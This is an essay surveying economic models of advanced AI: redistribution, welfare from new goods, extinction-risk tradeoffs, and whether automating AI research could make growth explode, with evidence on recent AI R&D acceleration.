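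In the extreme scenario, restoring the lost income of cognitive workers would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues say has no precedent as a response to technological change. Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks this overstates the difficulty, because over ten years much of the adjustment can happen as older accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead. Governments can also shift taxes from wages to consumption, and capital owners would pay part of the consumption tax. He calculates that shifting taxes worth 5% of GDP would give workers net relief of 2.75% of GDP.

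That is less than a third of the 9%, and it would go to workers in general, not just those who lost income. Tabarrok's precedents are also smaller. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners was a single payment of roughly 5%. He is right that a much richer economy could afford the transfers, but his examples don't show that a government would make them year after year.

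### Does more output make people better off?

Consumers gain more from cheaper goods when those goods can replace the other things they buy. Nordhaus studied this in a model with ordinary goods and goods that computers produce. Suppose a consumer spends half her income on each, and computer-made goods become 100 times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, she is as well off as if her income had risen 3.3-fold, and computer-made goods fall to 9% of her spending. Further price cuts can't raise her gain beyond fourfold. If the elasticity is 2, her gain is about 50-fold, and computer-made goods rise to 99% of her spending.

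In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle expects something like the first case. She argues that most studies of AI, including Anthropic's scenarios, look at how much more the economy could produce and neglect what the extra production is for. In her view, economic value comes from meeting human needs. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth, yet electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP. She expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, as value shifts toward human relationships.

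Her examples show that a technology can improve life enormously and still become a small part of the economy. But printing and electricity left most other work to people, so they are a weaker guide to machines that could do nearly all of it. Keyun Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that AI may shape people's wants while satisfying them. If so, spending might not show that people live better, even when it reflects what they want. Ruan proposes judging economies by how well people flourish, but doesn't offer a formula.

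Trammell has studied a different gap between output and welfare. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. More horses make people better off only up to a limit, and new kinds of goods raise that limit. He thinks a middle-class American today is better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else.

In Trammell's model, people divide their spending c equally among n goods, and with one plausible choice of parameter, their welfare is n(1 − n/c). If they spend 10 on one good, their welfare is 0.9, and even unlimited spending could raise it only to 1. If they split the same 10 between two goods, it is 1.6. Growth theorists usually assume instead that enough of the old goods can make up for the lack of new ones. Trammell concludes that standard models typically understate the welfare benefits of growth, according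 to his paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023). A 100-fold rise in output from AI could therefore raise welfare much more if it includes new kinds of goods than if it consists of more of today's.

Better technology can also leave later generations poorer. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, this happens because people save out of their wages. Suppose a young worker earns 100, saves 50, and doubles that money by retirement. If robots become four times as productive, the return on savings rises from 100% to 200%, but wages halve. The next worker earns 50, saves 25, and retires with 75 instead of 100. The only people who gain are those already retired when the robots improve.

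Trammell and Korinek say governments could prevent this by subsidizing investment or transferring income from the old to the young. Andrew Berg and coauthors point out that people who live off capital save more. That saving counters the prediction that output would fall, but it doesn't help a worker who has no capital.

Trammell and Korinek largely set aside the distribution of income. In 2025 they do note that AI has so far widened productivity gaps between people in debating and in running businesses in developing countries, but narrowed them in coding, customer service and writing. They also call for policies to deal with extreme concentration of capital. If the labor share approached zero, a household's relative income would depend almost entirely on what it owned or received from the government, and an average wage can't measure those differences between households.

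The survey's models also leave out the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh that danger against faster growth. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If nothing could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

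That last result depends on whether there is a limit to how good life can get. If so, people who are already well off would gain little from extreme wealth while risking everything they have. Without a limit, the gains could outweigh the risk. Trammell's model allows welfare to rise without limit as new goods appear, which weakens the case for giving up the technology. But even without a limit, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a very large amount to make it safer.

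## Could automating research make growth explode?

The models so far take the pace of technological progress as given. To study AI that does research, Trammell and Korinek turn to a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ

Here A means technology in general, not just capital-augmenting technology, R is research input, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research. It is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work and can't do every step at once. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

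Suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5. Four times as many researchers make technology grow only twice as fast. Once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers improves it at about 35% of the old rate, and restoring the old rate takes eight times as many researchers. Growth therefore keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays constant. Steady growth requires a growing research workforce, which in the long run requires a growing population. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because research explains progress inside the model while population growth comes from outside it.

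Technology's steady growth rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. Nicholas Bloom and coauthors estimated that λ/β is about 1/3, as in the example. If the population grew 1% a year and the share of people in research stayed constant, technology would grow about 0.33% a year. Technology has grown faster than that because a rising share of people went into research, but that share can't rise forever.

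### If machines do only the research

Suppose machines can do research but production still needs people. Output is then roughly proportional to AL, and the stock of machines grows in line with output, so AL takes the place of R:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) × L^λ

Better technology now makes more research possible. If λ exceeds β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and growth becomes a Type II explosion, in which output approaches infinity at a finite date. If the two are equal, even a constant population can sustain exponential growth. If λ is smaller, the feedback is too weak to sustain exponential growth with a constant population. In the example, doubling technology doubles the number of research machines, but maintaining the growth rate takes eight times as many.

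With Bloom's estimate, automating research alone doesn't make growth explode. It raises the steady growth rate of technology from one third of population growth (λ/β) to one half (λ/(β − λ)). If the population grows 1% a year, technology grows 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

The economy could grow much faster on the way there. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software matched the brain in capability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months, and after five more years at that pace it could run 640 million. If they all did research, total research input would be about 65 times what human researchers provide now, and technology could become about four times better before its growth fell back to the starting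 rate.

Such a burst has room to happen because information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP. The burst might also produce the machines that automate everything else. Trammell and Korinek therefore think an acceleration that would be temporary in theory could be permanent in practice.

### Why AI might get more out of research

The estimate of 1/3 is for human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why the ratio could be higher for machines. A bigger research budget has so far bought more brains that communicate slowly with each other. They compare this to a world where people had to live on separate farms and couldn't gather in laboratories or cities. With AI, a bigger budget could also buy a larger, better integrated system, which might consider combinations of ideas too big for one person. That would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to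 find.

AI developers can also copy their best model, whereas a growing human workforce must include less able researchers. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that, without this decline in average ability, λ/β would be about 3/5. At that value, automating research alone would raise steady growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth, but it still wouldn't make growth explode.

Some industries have much higher ratios. The semiconductor research workforce has grown only one fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which suggests a ratio of about 5. In software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which puts the ratio above one.

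These two figures matter most, since research can explode by itself only if the ratio is above one. They are also the easiest to overstate, because both are calculated as if all of an industry's progress came from its own researchers. But chipmakers also borrow ideas from other fields, and AI researchers have had more and more computing power for their experiments.

### What could hold automated research back?

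Some knowledge comes only from doing things in the world. If research needs data from factories, hospitals and offices, even a million brilliant AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate it. To test how much data has mattered for AI itself, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. This only partly supports the idea that data can be a bottleneck, because some of the gain came from better filtering of text, which AI could also do.

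Experiments also take time, so more research might barely speed up progress. Bloom's method can't rule this out because it identifies only the ratio of λ to β, and both could be very small. If λ were 0.01 and β were 0.03, the ratio would still be 1/3, but a thousand times more research would speed up progress by only 7%. With λ = 0.5 and the same ratio, progress would be about 32 times faster, so the estimate is consistent with either an enormous burst of growth or almost none.

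In an extreme case, technology cannot grow faster than some fixed rate, however many researchers there are, because each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. Automation would then bring growth closer to that limit but not past it. Better computers might raise the limit by making experiments faster, but Trammell and Korinek say we can currently only speculate about how much.

In the semi-endogenous model, according to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the developed world already grows about as fast as it can, so relieving the shortage of researchers makes a big difference. In other models, the limit on growth is the incentive to invent. An inventor profits only until somebody invents something better, a process economists call creative destruction. Suppose a new chip design costs $10 billion to develop and earns $5 billion a year. The investment makes sense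 only if the firm expects to stay ahead for more than two years. If automated research lets rivals catch up in one year, the firm may not invest.

Many models of this type already treat capital as the only input to research, and they still don't predict an explosion. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe one where partial automation slows growth, because AI speeds up one of two stages of invention and so shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other.

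Creative destruction is a weaker limit than slow experiments, because it affects what is profitable for private firms, not what is technically possible. Governments could pay for research that firms would find unprofitable, and a company that used its inventions to improve its own AI might benefit even if it never sold them.

### Automating research and production together

If machines also do much of the work of production, better technology pays for more research than before. Suppose the population is constant and output is proportional to A × K^α, where α is capital's share of output. In the long run capital grows in line with output, which makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If research uses capital with exponent λ, then

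growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth explodes if λ/(1 − α) exceeds β, or equivalently if λ/β exceeds 1 − α. With α at today's one third, doubling technology eventually raises the capital stock 2.8-fold. With α at two thirds, it raises the capital stock eightfold. At Bloom's ratio, an eightfold increase is just enough for steady growth, and any higher α makes growth explode.

| λ/β | Basis of the estimate | Research needed when technology doubles | Capital share needed for an explosion |
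|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Whole economy (Bloom) | 8 times as much | above 67% |
| 3/5 | Same, without falling researcher ability | 3.2 times as much | above 40% |
| above 1 | AI software | less than twice as much | any |
| 5 | Semiconductors | 1.15 times as much | any |

Full automation of production satisfies the condition easily. If natural resources receive 5% of income and capital the other 95%, λ/β only has to exceed 0.05. The fixed supply of natural resources, which rules out an explosion when technology improves at a constant rate, doesn't prevent one when machines also do the research. At Ekerdt and Wu's ratio, capital's share would only have to exceed 40%, which is not far above its present level, so production wouldn't need to be anywhere near fully automated.

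The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. At a capital share of 95%, doubling technology eventually multiplies the capital stock by about a million, which would take a long time to build. If resources are a gross complement to everything else, their share of income rises as capital accumulates. At Bloom's ratio, growth would keep accelerating until that share reached one third.

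A loop like this may have operated before. Michael Kremer used the same equations, with people in place of capital, to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. Better technology fed more people, who had more ideas. This shows that growth can accelerate for a very long time when an input to research expands with output. But the acceleration was extremely slow by modern standards, and it ended once societies stopped having more children as they grew richer.

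### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

The equations above treat technology as one thing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) divides research into sectors whose discoveries help each other. In its model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

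In a simplified example, combining sectors can make growth explode even when software research alone would not. Suppose AI does all software research, and software's λ/β is 0.9, just too low for an explosion. A 1% increase in effective AI researchers then supports a 0.9% improvement in software. Suppose AI also does 5% of the work in chip research, where λ/β is 5. The same increase supports a 0.25% improvement in chips (5% of 5). Better software and better chips both increase the number of effective AI researchers, so the initial 1% increase leads to a further 1.15% increase, and the next increase is larger still.

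In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. In September 2026, Korinek told Cole about his latest paper on automated AI research and said that a growth explosion might follow full automation "within as little as three years". That is the fast end of a range, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the six-year figure.

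Both figures count from the point when AI can do all AI research, so neither is a prediction of when an explosion would happen. The calibration may also exaggerate how much automated researchers could achieve, because some of the recent progress credited to research effort may have come from bigger computing budgets. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding, because the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate.

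In April 2025 the same group presented the work as *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* Their slides opened by predicting that automated AI engineers would overcome all the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. The new title refers to when an explosion happens rather than whether automating AI research is enough, which suits a result that relies on at least some automation in other sectors.

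In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The odds are about 50% for software improvements, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgments, not statistical estimates, and the loops with higher odds also depend on more physical work.

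### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, published an investigation of research at Anthropic, where Korinek now works. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from increasing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had said it might be about to meet. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

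The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI caused the change. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents could not yet do much research then. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, and this may be because it adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures.

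Even if AI did cause the doubling, that wouldn't show that λ exceeds β. In Jones's equation, any large increase in research input speeds up progress for a while. An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating as ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Labs have roughly doubled their speed without running short of computing power for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still come later.

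A second dataset is OpenAI's published pretraining losses, which measure how badly its models predict unseen text before further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The data cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code.

Automated research would produce this kind of acceleration, but delayed human work and larger training runs could also explain it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the trend changed just when it released a model combining two years of research. If so, the steep part of the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

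Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Loss can also change without a matching change in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in OpenAI's loss that does not appear in two capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

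The evidence for faster AI progress is therefore stronger than the evidence about its cause. The most useful test would be to hold computing power constant and see whether progress keeps accelerating, but no lab has done this.

### Would economic data give any warning?

Trammell and Korinek say that the theory of a research-led explosion "predicts minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators". If so, normal growth today is no evidence against an explosion soon. They report that one of them, in unpublished work, has extended Nordhaus's tests to 2025 and still found no sign of an explosion. The supply chains for robots and computer equipment also show little sign of one.

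GDP might track such a change poorly. In September 2026, Korinek said that AI isn't yet visible in macroeconomic data, although by some measures its production grows by more than 2,000% a year. If AI made up just 0.1% of GDP and the statistics fully counted that growth, AI would add two percentage points to GDP growth. So either those measures overstate AI's economic value or GDP leaves out much of it.

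The claim is most convincing for software, which can improve on chips that companies already own. An explosion that also depended on automated production would be easier to see coming, because companies would have to order chip factories, power plants and robots, and that spending would appear in investment data. At Bloom's ratio, capital's share of income would also have to rise from one third to two thirds. Statisticians would almost certainly notice that change, though it might come quickly.

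There are also less conventional indicators. Capital's share of spending on AI research is already rising rapidly, and METR's measurements could reveal an acceleration inside a lab well before it affected GDP. The survey's argument implies that GDP can't confirm the theory in advance either, since growth would look ordinary whether an explosion was two years away or never going to happen.
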